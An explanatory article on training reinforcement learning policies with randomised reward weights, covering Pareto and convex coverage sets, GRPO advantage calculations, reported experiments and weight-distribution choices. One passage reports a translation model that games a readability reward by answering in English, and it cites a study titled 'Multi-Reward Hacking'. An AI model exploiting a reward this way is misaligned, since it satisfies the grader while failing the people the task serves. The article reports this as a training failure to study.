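# Randomised reward scalarisation: training reinforcement learning policies to cover trade-offs between objectives

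## Rewards with several components and what covering the trade-offs means

Reinforcement learning trains a system by letting it act, scoring what it did, and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score often has several parts. When a language model learns to write programs, the grader usually runs each program against a list of tests and records whether it passes each one. In *Vector Policy Optimization*, Bahlous-Boldi, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained a model this way on competitive programming problems with up to 32 tests each, so the score for a single program could be a list of 32 zeros and ones.

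The common next step is to average the list and train on the average, which loses information. Suppose one program handles large inputs but crashes on unusual ones, another does the reverse, and each passes half the tests. Both average 0.5, so a training method that receives only the average cannot distinguish between them.

Randomised reward scalarisation keeps the list of reward components and, during training, combines them using randomly drawn weights instead of one fixed set. The aim is a system whose answers cover many trade-offs between the components. Some ways of using random weights produce distinct specialists, but others produce a single compromise.

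### Policies, reward vectors and weightings

A policy is the rule a system uses to act, and it assigns a probability to each available action in every situation. A language model is a policy whose situation is the prompt plus whatever it has written so far. In tasks with many steps, the return is the sum of the rewards, usually with a discount factor γ below 1 that shrinks later rewards. When a model writes one answer and receives one grade, the return is that single reward.

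With d objectives, a response y receives a reward vector $r(y) = (r_1, \dots, r_d)$, one number per objective. A weighting w is a list of d non-negative weights that sum to 1. Scalarisation means turning the reward vector into one number, most often by the weighted sum

$$w \cdot r = w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + \dots + w_d r_d.$$

The weights are like prices, a comparison that comes from *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2013). If a mine yields several minerals, the vector lists the kilos of each, and the weighted sum is the value of the haul at current (normalised) prices. When prices change, a different way of running the mine may become the best one.

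### Four programs

Suppose a programming problem has forty tests, twenty with large inputs and twenty with edge cases. The two reward components are the share of each group that a program passes, with weight p on large inputs and 1 − p on edge cases. The model can write four programs.

| Program | Reward vector | Weighted sum | Best when |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | p | p is above 0.7 |
| B | (0, 1) | 1 − p | p is below 0.3 |
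| C | (0.7, 0.7) | 0.7 | p is between 0.3 and 0.7 |
| D | (0.8, 0.3) | 0.3 + 0.5p | never |

One solution Pareto-dominates another when it is at least as good on every component and better on at least one. A solution that nothing dominates is Pareto-optimal. All four programs pass this test, including D: C handles fewer large inputs than D does, and A handles fewer edge cases, so neither of them dominates it. The Pareto front is the set of reward vectors that belong to Pareto-optimal solutions, which here means all four points. (Usage wobbles a little. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning*, keep "Pareto set" for the solutions and "Pareto front" for their values, while Roijers and colleagues call the policies themselves the front.)

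But D is not the best solution under any weighting. It comes closest at p = 0.7, where it scores 0.65 and both A and C score 0.7. This is because D lies below the straight line from C to A on a plot of the two components. A solution is called supported if it is the single best one for some range of weightings, so A, B and C are supported and D is Pareto-optimal but unsupported. Scoring functions other than weighted sums can select D.

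The multi-objective convex hull contains every solution that is best or tied for best under at least one weighting. It is narrower than the geometric convex hull. For example, a program that fails all forty tests would be a corner of the geometric hull of these points, but the multi-objective hull excludes it because it is not best under any weighting.

A convex coverage set is any subset of the convex hull that still contains a best solution for every weighting. In the example, the hull and the coverage set are both {A, B, C}, but the two can differ when solutions tie. A fifth program at (0.85, 0.35), halfway between A and C, would tie with them for the best score only at p = 0.7. It would belong to the hull, but a coverage set could omit it because A and C score equally well at that weighting. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues note that the smallest convex coverage set contains only the supported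 solutions.

A Pareto coverage set needs one solution for each Pareto-optimal reward vector, so that for any other solution the system could have produced, some member of the set matches or dominates it. Here the set contains all four programs.

### Which set a problem calls for

Roijers and colleagues argue for a utility-based approach to problems with several objectives, which begins with the person who will use the result. They contrast it with the axiomatic approach, common in the older literature, which assumes that the Pareto front is the solution. Someone eventually has to pick one policy, and doing so applies a function that turns a vector of values into a single utility, even if the user never states that function. Training therefore has to deliver a set that contains a best policy for every utility function the user might have. Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Objective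 Multi-Agent Decision Making*, describe this derivation as working backwards, from how the policy will be used, to how it is chosen, to what the learning algorithm should output.

The permitted utility functions determine which set is needed. If the function is a weighted sum with unknown weights, a convex coverage set is enough. If we know only that more of each component never lowers utility, the user needs a Pareto coverage set when policies must be deterministic. When policies may randomise, a convex coverage set is enough again, because mixtures of its policies can match or beat any policy it leaves out. For example, a policy that writes A one time in three and C two times in three has an expected reward vector of about (0.8, 0.47), which dominates D. The mixture has to be between neighbours, since half A and half B averages (0.5, 0.5), which is worse than C on both components. Roijers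 and colleagues found it surprising that, on this analysis, the Pareto coverage set, the most popular solution concept in the field, is strictly necessary only when utilities are non-linear and policies are deterministic.

A justified reason to look for fewer solutions can save computation, because a Pareto front can be enormous and the number of undominated solutions typically grows exponentially with the number of objectives. *On Generalization Across Environments In Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the utility-based approach as the more prevalent of the two, but objects that it requires a utility function with a known formula, fixed in advance. That seems too strong when a user simply chooses from a finished list of policies. The objection is fair for randomised scalarisation, which needs a formula to apply its random weights.

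Roijers and colleagues describe three scenarios in which reducing a vector of rewards to a single reward is impossible, infeasible or undesirable. They are responding to the objection that vectors are unnecessary. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis" holds that every goal can be expressed as maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal. If so, a designer could choose the weights, combine the components into one reward and use ordinary methods.

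In the first scenario, the weights are unknown at training time and become known later. For example, a transport authority wants short journeys and little pollution. It can put a price on both, but the market price of pollution credits changes daily. Recomputing the plan every morning may be infeasible, but the authority can compute a coverage set once and pick from it each day. In the second scenario, nobody can ever state the weights. A committee may be unable to say what a spoilt view is worth in minutes of travel time, but still be able to choose between two concrete plans. In the third, the weights are known but the utility function is not a weighted sum, so the rewards no longer add up step by step and standard algorithms fail.

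The list omits the case where the weights are known and the objectives are combined as a weighted sum. Roijers and colleagues see no difficulty there, because one can scalarise the reward and train a single policy.

The second standard survey, *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021), extends this classification. It replaces the earlier survey's unknown weights with unknown utility functions and adds three scenarios. In the first, the system may question the user while it is still learning. In the second, the user's preferences may change over time, as when a new government inherits the last one's purchasing plans. In the third, the user may review a chosen policy and discover that the objectives were wrong. For instance, a traffic controller may keep average pollution low but concentrate it around a school, in which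 case "pollution" should become two objectives.

Hayes and colleagues also criticise the usual practice, in which an engineer sets some penalties, looks at the behaviour, adjusts the penalties and stops once the result seems acceptable. They call this process semi-blind and object that it leaves engineers to guess at trade-offs that someone else should decide. Their best evidence is a pair of studies on engaging a wet clutch quickly and smoothly. The first used one scalar reward and got acceptable results. The second tried several utility functions with various settings and found some policies better than the first study's. The studies show that a hand-tuned reward can miss better solutions, but they cover a single engineering problem, so they are little evidence of how often this happens.

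### Averaging first or scoring first

Policies behave randomly, and so do many environments, which means that a policy has a spread of possible reward vectors. There are two ways to get from that spread to one number. The first averages the vectors and then applies the utility function u to the average. The second applies u to each outcome and then averages the scores. With R standing for the vector of returns from one run,

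$$\text{scalarised expected return} = u(\mathbb{E}[R]), \qquad \text{expected scalarised return} = \mathbb{E}[u(R)].$$

With a weighted sum, scoring the average reward vector gives the same result as averaging the scores of individual programs, because a weighted sum is linear. With other scoring functions, the two results can differ greatly. Suppose a user multiplies the two components because a program that fails either group of tests entirely is worthless. One policy writes A or B with equal probability, and another always writes D. The first policy's average vector is (0.5, 0.5), whose product is 0.25, slightly above D's 0.24. But every program the first policy writes scores zero, so its average score is also zero, far below D's 0.24.

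The right order depends on how the policy will be used. If one user runs it many times and the results accumulate, it makes sense to average first. If each run stands alone, it makes sense to score first. The usual example is a patient who gets one course of treatment and doesn't care how the average patient fares. Hayes and colleagues use the example of a commuter, whose early days can make up for late ones if the employer is relaxed, but not if each late arrival brings a fine.

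Roijers and colleagues knew of no research on multi-objective decision processes that scored outcomes before averaging them. Hayes and colleagues still found the approach badly understudied, and wrote that nobody had yet defined a coverage set for it. One obstacle is that with a non-linear utility, the value of the next step depends on the reward already accumulated. This invalidates the Bellman equation, the recursion behind many reinforcement learning algorithms. A language model that receives one grade for one finished answer avoids this problem because it has no earlier reward to accumulate.

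The distinction also limits the argument about mixtures, because the policy that writes A a third of the time and C otherwise dominates D only on average. Someone who asks for one program gets either A or C, never a program with the average rewards (0.8, 0.47). If that person's utility favours D, a convex coverage set is not enough.

### Covering by sampling

In the terms of these surveys, randomised scalarisation approximates a coverage set. It draws weightings, trains for good scores under them, and relies on the weightings being varied enough.

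The idea is older than language models. Roijers and colleagues describe early work on water reservoirs that ran a standard learner repeatedly with different weights. They also describe a later method for the same problem that gave the learner the weights as an extra input and filled its training data with randomly generated weights. They question how a finite number of runs could be sure to cover infinitely many weightings.

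With a finite number of possible responses, every supported solution scores highest over a range of weightings, not just at one point, so random draws will eventually hit each range. If p is uniform between 0 and 1, a draw favours B with probability 0.3, C with 0.4 and A with 0.3. Ten draws then hit all three ranges about 94 percent of the time. However, a range only 0.01 wide takes a hundred draws on average to hit, and with dozens of objectives there may be a great many ranges that narrow. A draw that favours A also helps only if the policy then learns to write A without losing the ability to write B and C.

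Chen and colleagues divide multi-objective methods for neural networks into those that produce one balanced solution, those that produce a finite set of solutions, and those that produce a continuous family from which a user can choose a solution for any preference. Methods of the third kind normally draw the weighting at random during training. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Using Routed Ensembles and Trajectory Attribution* (2026), for example, aims to learn a policy that takes the weighting as an input, and evaluates it across a distribution of target weightings.

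"Covering" can also mean something weaker. *Covering Multiple Objectives with a Small Set of Solutions Using Bayesian Optimization* (2025) looks for a few solutions such that each objective has at least one solution that does well on it. {A, B} meets that standard perfectly, but it leaves a large gap in the middle of the range of weightings, where C is needed. If the set may contain only one solution, the criterion reduces to a plain sum of the objectives, and specialising no longer has any advantage.

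### When the target weighting is already known

The surveys' reasons for wanting coverage do not apply to the opening programming example. The target weighting w*, used to judge the finished system, is known from the start and counts every test equally. The scoring function is also a weighted sum, so one policy trained on one weighting should be enough.

Some recent work aims for coverage even here because of how such models learn. Policy-gradient methods sample responses from the current policy and compute, for each one, how to change the model's parameters to make it more probable. They then combine these changes into one update, multiplying each by the response's advantage, which is positive if the response earned more reward than expected and negative if it earned less. The methods differ mainly in how they estimate the expected reward, and many train a second network to predict it.

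Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, has no second network. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt and compares them with one another. If response i has score $s_i$, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{s_i - \text{mean}(s_1, \dots, s_G)}{\text{std}(s_1, \dots, s_G)},$$

where G is the size of the group. The saving is considerable, since the predicting network is typically as large as the model itself, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Two brakes keep the updates in check: a cap on how much any one response's probability can profitably change per update, and a penalty for drifting away from a reference model. Because the advantage is purely relative, GRPO usually needs many more samples per prompt than its predecessors, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. Not much seems to be lost in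 exchange. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that in the limit GRPO does as well as a method that has access to the true expected score.

When the four programs are in one group and scored at equal weights, A and B each score 0.5, C scores 0.7 and D scores 0.55. The advantages are roughly −0.76 for A and B, +1.68 for C and −0.15 for D. The update therefore raises the probability of C and lowers that of the other three. After many such rounds, the model writes C nearly every time.

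Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues agree that this should happen if the model gets one attempt. But they point out that deployed systems increasingly sample many candidates, score them all, and keep the best, or feed the promising ones back to the model for revision. Thirty near-copies of C give such a search few distinct candidates to choose from or revise. Vector Policy Optimization, their method for training a model to write several different answers at once, is meant to provide more variety. Performance is still measured under the fixed, known w*.

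Their case for this rests on two separate claims. The first is about training. A strategy that scores poorly under w* today might become the best one under w* with refinement, but training on w* alone suppresses it before that can happen. Random weightings preserve it for longer, so they act as a kind of exploration. The second claim is about the search. Suppose the model in the example has never found C. Of A, B and D, the best at equal weights is D, so GRPO narrows towards D. A search that only picks the highest score from a pool of A's and B's would do worse, 0.5 against 0.55. But a search that can revise its candidates has one program that handles every large input and another that handles every edge case, and a program that combined them would pass all forty tests.

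Neither claim follows from the definitions. If the model can already write C reliably and no better program is within reach, A and B just take up room in the pool. Coverage under a known weighting can help if training would otherwise settle too early, or if the search can build on partial successes. Only experiments can show how often it does.

Choosing among candidates can also make averaging first give a different result from scoring first, even though the scores are weighted sums. A policy that always writes a program worth (0.5, 0.5) has the same average vector as one that flips a coin between A and B, so with a single attempt they tie under every weighting. If each policy gets two attempts and keeps the better one, with 0.9 of the weight on large inputs, the first policy still scores 0.5. The second produces at least one A three times out of four, and its expected score is 0.7.

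## Why random weights alone train an average

The simplest way to randomise a reward is to keep the training method and randomise only the weights on the objectives. For each prompt, the trainer draws a set of weights, uses it to turn every answer's reward vector into a score, and trains on the scores. The policy never receives the weights, and each answer's score doesn't depend on the other answers.

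Training with randomly drawn weights produces the same policy as ordinary training on a single fixed weighting, even though a draw that favours large inputs rewards program A and one that favours edge cases rewards program B.

### The averaging identity

Let π be the policy, y an answer it writes and w the weighting. Since the policy does not receive w, the answer and the weighting are independent. A weighted sum is also linear in w, so an answer's average score over many draws equals its score under the average weighting $\bar{w}$:

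$$\mathbb{E}_{w}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[w \cdot r(y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\mathbb{E}[w] \cdot r(y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[\bar{w} \cdot r(y)].$$

Training with random weights maximises the left side, and training under the mean weighting maximises the right side. The two sides are equal for every policy, so the same policies are optimal for both. If the draws are uniform over all weightings of d components, the mean weighting gives each component 1/d, which is the plain average that randomisation was supposed to replace. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues note this as the special case of their objective in which the model writes only one answer.

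In the running example, the weight p on large inputs is uniform between 0 and 1, so its mean is 0.5 and each program averages its equal-weight score: 0.50 for A and B, 0.70 for C and 0.55 for D. A policy that writes the four programs with probabilities a, b, c and d therefore earns

$$0.50a + 0.50b + 0.70c + 0.55d,$$

which is at most 0.70, and reaches 0.70 only if the policy always writes C.

Mixing options cannot beat this, because a randomising policy earns a weighted average of what its options earn, so some single option does at least as well. *Multi-Objective Causal Bandits* (2026) makes this point for a fixed weighted sum. Even a policy that writes B, C and A as often as each one wins (30, 40 and 30 percent of the time) averages only 0.58, because it often writes A when the drawn weights favour B.

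A policy that knew p could write the winner every time. It would write B when p is below 0.3 and score 1 − p, which averages 0.85 over that range. It would write A when p is above 0.7, again averaging 0.85, and C in between for 0.70. Its overall average is

$$0.3 \times 0.85 + 0.4 \times 0.70 + 0.3 \times 0.85 = 0.79.$$

The extra 0.09 comes entirely from matching the program to the draw, which a policy that does not know the draw cannot do.

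The same problem arises with random reward functions that are not weighted sums. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues, 2026) considers arbitrary random reward functions and notes that standard policy gradients often collapse to average, unspecialised behaviour. The average of many reward functions is itself a reward function, and some single answer is always best under it. If two reward functions are exact opposites, their average is zero everywhere and the policy learns nothing. Scoring single answers non-linearly doesn't solve the problem. Suppose each reward function accepts one answer, no two accept the same answer, and all the functions have equal weight. The expected score is then proportional to the total probability the policy gives to accepted answers, so a policy that always gives one of them does as well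 as a policy that gives all of them equally often.

### The average need not be a compromise

C is a balanced program, but the identity guarantees only the best answer under the mean weighting, which can be lopsided. Suppose the model's attempts at C work 60 percent of the time and otherwise fail every test. C's expected score then drops to 0.42, and training settles on D, which handles only 30 percent of the edge cases.

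In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) study this effect with two pass-or-fail rewards, such as correctness and brevity. In their mathematical model, one action always earns the easy reward and another earns the hard one only some of the time. They prove that under equal weights the average GRPO update leads to the easy action from any starting point. The same holds without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, and for the exact policy gradient. In their experiments, Qwen3-4B's success rate within four attempts was 0.220 when it trained on the sum of correctness and brevity, and 0.581 when brevity counted only for correct answers.

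Training can remove variety even when two programs tie. If a model can write only A, B or a program that fails everything, A and B tie under equal weights and any mixture of them is optimal. But in Li and colleagues' analysis of this case, whichever of the two starts out more probable ends up with all the probability, unless they start out equally probable.

### How GRPO bends the identity

The identity is exact for the plain policy gradient, whose expected update follows the gradient of the expected reward. It remains exact when the group's mean score is subtracted, as in GRPO. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows that this is the same as subtracting the mean of the other answers' scores, up to a constant factor that the learning rate can absorb. GRPO then divides by the group's standard deviation, and this step does change the objective.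 A variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division.

For any one group of answers, the division multiplies the update by a single positive number. *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that for one problem with pass-or-fail rewards, this does not change the direction of the expected update. The direction can change only when training adds updates from several problems, because each problem has its own multiplier. Random weightings have a similar effect because the multiplier varies from draw to draw.

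In a group that contains each of the four programs once, the standard deviation of the scores is about 0.08 at p = 0.5 and about 0.30 at p = 0.9. GRPO divides by this standard deviation, so it magnifies score differences about twelvefold at p = 0.5 and about threefold at p = 0.9. The resulting advantages are as follows.

| Program | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 | Average over uniform p |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.76 | +0.94 | −0.37 |
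| B | −0.76 | −1.68 | −0.38 |
| C | +1.68 | +0.29 | +0.82 |
| D | −0.15 | +0.45 | −0.07 |

The values in the last column have nearly the same proportions as those in the column for p = 0.5, but are about half as large. So for this group, random weights under GRPO push the policy in almost the same direction as fixed equal weights, but less strongly.

In other cases, dividing by the standard deviation can change which answer training favours. Suppose there are five components and only two kinds of answer. X scores 0.18 on every component, while Y scores 1 on the first and 0 on the rest. Under the mean weighting, Y is better, with 0.20 against 0.18. However, Y beats X only when the first weight exceeds 0.18, which happens in 0.82⁴, or about 45 percent, of uniform draws. When a group contains only two distinct scores, the division removes the size of the gap between them, so only how often each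 answer wins matters. GRPO therefore drifts towards X, while the plain policy gradient drifts towards Y.

Either way, the policy tends toward one answer. With three or more kinds of answer, these majority votes can form a cycle (X usually beats Y, Y usually beats Z, and Z usually beats X), and a mixture might then persist. But that would only be because the scores happened to form a cycle, since the division doesn't reward an answer for differing from the others.

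### The Random-w experiment

Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues tested random weights alone as a baseline, which they call Random-w. It is GRPO with one change: each training example gets its own weighting, drawn uniformly, which the model never sees. They ran it on four tasks:

- MuSiQue, where the model answers questions by combining several paragraphs
- Maze, where no route within the step limit can reach both the gold corner and the diamond corner
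- EUREQA, where the model identifies a chain of five hidden entities
- ToolRL, where the model calls software tools

The main measure is best@30, the highest score under the target weighting w* among 30 sampled answers, averaged over prompts. The table also gives the spread, which is the average distance between the reward vectors of two answers to the same prompt. This distance is the sum of the absolute differences over all components. The spread could be as high as four or five on these tasks.

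| Task | Passes over the data | best@30, GRPO | best@30, Random-w | Spread, GRPO | Spread, Random-w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 1 | 0.728 | 0.728 | 0.054 | 0.061 |
| Maze | 3 | 0.432 | 0.432 | 0.003 | 0.090 |
| EUREQA | 6 | 0.236 | 0.237 | 0.119 | 0.105 |
| ToolRL | 20 | 0.925 | 0.907 | 0.044 | 0.064 |

Random weights did not raise best@30 by more than 0.001 on any task. Maze is the clearest test because its design guarantees that specialised routes exist. Random-w had slightly more spread there, but its best of three was lower than GRPO's (0.414 against 0.432), and it caught up only with all 30 samples. Before training, the model prompted in the same way had a spread of 0.905 and a best@30 of 0.714. Both training methods removed most of the variety that a search could have used.

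One way the experiment differs from the identity is that Random-w draws each example's weighting once and keeps it for every pass over the data. A model that sees the same prompts often enough could therefore memorise each prompt's weighting. That cannot have happened on MuSiQue, where training made a single pass. On ToolRL, training made twenty passes and used the same arbitrary weighting for a given prompt each time. This might explain why Random-w fell behind there, but the gap could also be noise, since each method had only one training run per task.

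On MuSiQue, the target weighting counts the final answer three times as much as each citation, while the mean of the random draws counts all five components equally. By the identity, Random-w should therefore match GRPO trained on equal weights, but the GRPO run in the table did not use equal weights. The two runs still tied, and their best answer accuracy among 30 samples was nearly the same, 0.445 for Random-w and 0.447 for GRPO. This is probably because the same responses are best under both weightings. On the other three tasks the target is the plain average, so the comparison is direct.

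A further MuSiQue experiment also evaluated the models under random weightings. With 24 samples per prompt during training, Random-w's best of three averaged 0.839 over these weightings and plain GRPO's 0.841, although this evaluation might have been expected to favour Random-w.

These results also limit the scope of Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues' argument that random weights act as a kind of exploration. Random-w sometimes rewards strategies that score poorly under w*, as when A earns +0.94 at p = 0.9. But other draws penalise A, and on average it loses. If random weights do help exploration, they need more than single-answer scoring to do so.

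### Three ways to get specialists

The identity assumes that one policy is used for every weighting, that the policy's input does not reveal which weighting applies, and that the grader scores each answer separately. Dropping any one of these assumptions can make specialising worthwhile.

**One option is to train a separate policy for each weighting.** In the example, runs at p = 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 would produce B, C and A. Each run is ordinary training, but someone has to choose the weightings in advance. This is reasonable with a few components and a small model, but the compute adds up quickly. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues' two competitive-programming runs took about 785 GPU-hours together, so ten weightings at that rate would take nearly 4,000. Evenly spaced weights also may not give evenly spaced behaviour. Li and colleagues found that a weight on the secondary reward that was safe at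 one model size failed at another.

When preferences differ between users or change over time, a policy that takes the weighting as an input avoids a new training run for each one. *In Search for Architectures and Loss Functions in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses this approach to cover all weighted sums with a single model. The policy's behaviour can now vary with the sampled weighting, which makes the 0.79 achievable. The method needs the weighting as an input during training, and someone must supply one at the time of use. The model must also use that input, and in Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues' maze test it ended up not using it.

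**Scoring a set of answers by its best member** removes the need to tell the model the weighting. For each random weighting, the grader counts only the highest score among a group of answers to one prompt. Three copies of C still average 0.70, but A, B and C together average 0.79. This suits systems that generate several candidates and can choose among them later, using tests, a judge or a person. It works poorly for a system that delivers its first answer unchecked.

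The model can write the set of answers as one sequence, as in Vector Policy Optimization, or the trainer can sample the answers independently, as GX-Chen and colleagues do. Independent samples need a different way of assigning credit. Subtracting the group mean is harmless when each answer has its own score, but Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* that it changes the objective once an answer's reward depends on the rest of the group. In the extreme case, every answer in the group receives the set's score, so all the rewards equal their mean, every advantage is zero, and GRPO learns nothing from the group.

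## Choosing how the weights are drawn

Separate policies, weight-conditioned policies and set-level scoring all need weightings. An engineer has to decide how to scale the reward components, which distribution to draw the weights from, and whether to draw them at random. These choices determine how often training rewards a specialist, which the usual uniform draw seldom does when each software test is a separate component.

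### Putting the components on a common scale

Equal weights do not give two components equal influence. Because GRPO's advantages are relative, a component matters only to the extent that it varies between the answers in a group. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, work out the effect for a plain sum of rewards. If the components are uncorrelated and the group is large, the correlation between component i and the advantage is

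$$\frac{\sigma_i}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \dots + \sigma_d^2}},$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of component i across answers. With standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98, so training nearly ignores the first component.

Random weights do not correct the imbalance when the second reward component is five times as large as the first. If the first component has weight p and the second 1 − p, the first has more influence only when p exceeds 5(1 − p), which means p above 5/6. When p is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, this happens in one draw out of six on average, and the second component has more influence in the rest.

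Ichihara and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B to translate English into Japanese with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. Under GRPO, readability rose from 0.67 to 0.90 while accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. In one case the model avoided difficult Japanese words by answering in English, which scored 0.99 for readability. Their remedy, MO-GRPO, subtracts the group mean from each reward component, divides by that component's standard deviation, then adds the components. It reached 0.66 on accuracy and 0.69 on readability. A language-model judge preferred MO-GRPO's translations over the untrained model's in 68.8 percent of cases, compared with 35.6 percent for GRPO and 42.6 percent for Dr. GRPO, which only omits the final division.

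*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) arrives at the same normalisation from a different problem. Suppose a group has two answers and two pass-or-fail rewards, and one answer fails both. GRPO gives the other answer an advantage of 0.71 whether it passes one or both, because dividing by the group's standard deviation removes the size of the gap. Normalising each reward separately gives 0.71 for passing one and 1.41 for passing both. GDPO then applies the weights, adds up the results and standardises the totals across the whole batch, so that adding more rewards does not make the updates larger. On a tool-calling task with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, it raised average accuracy from 30.2 to 32.8 percent and correct formatting from 76.3 to 80.7 percent, averaged over five runs.

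Normalising rewards puts them on the same scale but does not make them equally difficult to achieve. Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics with one reward for correct answers and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. Lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 and then 0.5 changed the share of over-long answers on AIME, a hard mathematics competition, by at most 1.3 percentage points under either GRPO or GDPO. Only a weight of 0.25 made a clear difference. If the same holds for random weights, many different draws will train the same behaviour.

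Giving the length reward only for correct answers worked better. Lowering its weight then steadily raised the share of over-long answers, as intended. With GDPO at equal weights, this restriction also raised AIME accuracy from 53.1 to 57.7 percent, though the share of over-long answers rose from 0.2 to 12.3 percent.

Group normalisation also changes the effective weighting. If one component has a standard deviation of 0.1 and another 0.3, dividing each by its standard deviation triples the relative weight of the first, and this factor differs from prompt to prompt. That is a problem when the target weighting applies to the raw scores. If the range of each component is known, rescaling it once to run from 0 to 1 is safer. Group normalisation suits reward models whose scale is unknown in advance. With set-level scoring, either kind of rescaling has to happen before the grader picks the best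 answer under each weighting, since rescaling afterwards cannot change which answer was picked.

Normalising the components may bring no gain when they already share a scale. In MuSiQue, a question-answering task, all five components lie between 0 and 1. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues found that the average best-of-three score on this task was 0.737 for GDPO, 0.741 for GRPO and 0.779 for VPO, which did not normalise the components.

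### Choosing the Dirichlet parameter

Random weightings are usually drawn from the symmetric Dirichlet distribution, which has one parameter, α. A draw consists of d independent samples from a gamma distribution with shape α, each divided by their sum. The average weight on each component is 1/d whatever α is, but α controls the spread. At α = 1, all weightings are equally likely. Below 1, most draws land near the corners, where one component has almost all the weight. Large values concentrate the draws near equal weights.

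In the four-program example with two components, α determines how often each program is the best.

| α | A best | C best | B best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46% | 7% | 46% |
| 1 | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| 10 | 3% | 93% | 3% |

At α = 10, specialists seldom win and training comes close to using equal weights. At α = 0.1 the balanced program C seldom wins, so a model that may write only two answers should write A and B. (Multi-axis max@K, a method for image generation, goes all the way and uses only the corners.)

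Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues used only α = 1. They prove that for any positive α, the best possible set of answers contains every supported solution if the set is large enough. But their sets have only three answers. When there are more supported solutions than a set can hold, α influences which ones are worth including. So far, we can learn more about this influence from calculation than from experiments.

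### When every test is a component

Uniform draws become more alike as the number of components grows. The weightings that give component i more than t form a smaller copy of the full set of weightings, shrunk by a factor of 1 − t in each of its d − 1 dimensions. The chance of drawing one is therefore $(1-t)^{d-1}$. Two components cannot both have more than half the weight, so for t = 1/2 the chances simply add up:

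$$P\big(\text{some } w_i > \tfrac{1}{2}\big) = d\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{d-1}.$$

| Components | Chance that one has more than half | Average largest weight |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.52 |
| 8 | 0.06 | 0.34 |
| 16 | 0.0005 | 0.21 |
| 32 | 0.000000015 | 0.13 |

With 32 components, the chance is about 1.5 in 100 million. The largest weight is still typically about four times the average, but programs tend to differ on whole blocks of tests, and the variation in individual weights largely cancels within a block. For example, the total weight on any 16 of the 32 tests averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.09.

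Giving each of the forty tests in the running example its own weight makes A, a specialist, less likely to beat C. If C passes 14 of the 20 tests in each group, A beats C only when the six large-input tests that C fails outweigh the fourteen edge-case tests that C passes. This happens in about 3 percent of uniform draws, compared with 30 percent when there were two components. Adding A to a set that already contains C raises the average best score by only 0.0014, compared with 0.045 with two components.

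Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues drew the weights uniformly over each problem's tests in their competitive-programming run. On problems with many tests, much of the training signal must therefore have resembled ordinary best-of-three training on the share of tests passed. VPO beat GRPO on competitive programming when the search could sample several programs, but this result does not show how much the random weights contributed. The two runs differed in the prompt and the scoring, and there was no best-of-three run with fixed weights.

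One possible remedy is to group the tests by type and draw one weight per group. This restores the two-component example exactly but requires knowing the groups. A smaller α does much the same without that knowledge. The parameters of a Dirichlet distribution add up when components are merged, so if each of the forty tests has α = 0.05, the total weight on the twenty large-input tests is again uniform between 0 and 1. However, a small α often puts most of the weight on a single test. With 32 tests and α = 1/32, one test has more than half the weight in about 72 percent of draws, so a faulty test could determine which program wins.

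### Lexicase selection and DALex

Evolutionary computation, which breeds programs over many generations, has long used a more extreme kind of random weighting, in which each test takes priority over all later ones. To choose each parent, lexicase selection puts the tests in a new random order and keeps only the programs that do best on the first test. From those it keeps the best on the second, and so on until one program is left.

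With the same forty tests and a population of A, B and C, lexicase selection picks A and B about 25 percent of the time each and C about half the time. Selecting on the average score would pick C every time. Lexicase selection puts the tests in a random order, which acts like a weighting in which each test outweighs all later tests combined. Weights drawn uniformly over dozens of tests almost never fall off that steeply, although Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues rightly describe lexicase selection as a relative of their method.

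DALex, which Andrew Ni, Li Ding and Lee Spector introduced in 2024, uses weighted sums to make nearly the same selections as lexicase selection. For each selection, it draws a normally distributed number for every test, exponentiates the numbers and divides each by their total to get the weights. It then picks the program with the best weighted score. The standard deviation of the normal draws controls how unequal the weights are. At 20, with 32 tests, the heaviest test typically has several hundred times the weight of the next, which is close to lexicase selection. Near zero, the weights are almost equal. DALex computes the scores by matrix multiplication, so it is much faster than filtering the population test by test, and it takes negligibly more computation than uniform draws.

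These methods preserve specialists because they select from a population, where a specialist that wins one selection can have offspring. A single policy has no population. DALex's steep weights still average out to equal weights, so when each answer is scored on its own, the averaging identity applies to them as much as to uniform ones. Steep weights could help a method that scores sets of answers, where a specialist needs to win only some of the draws.

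### Even weights, uneven solutions

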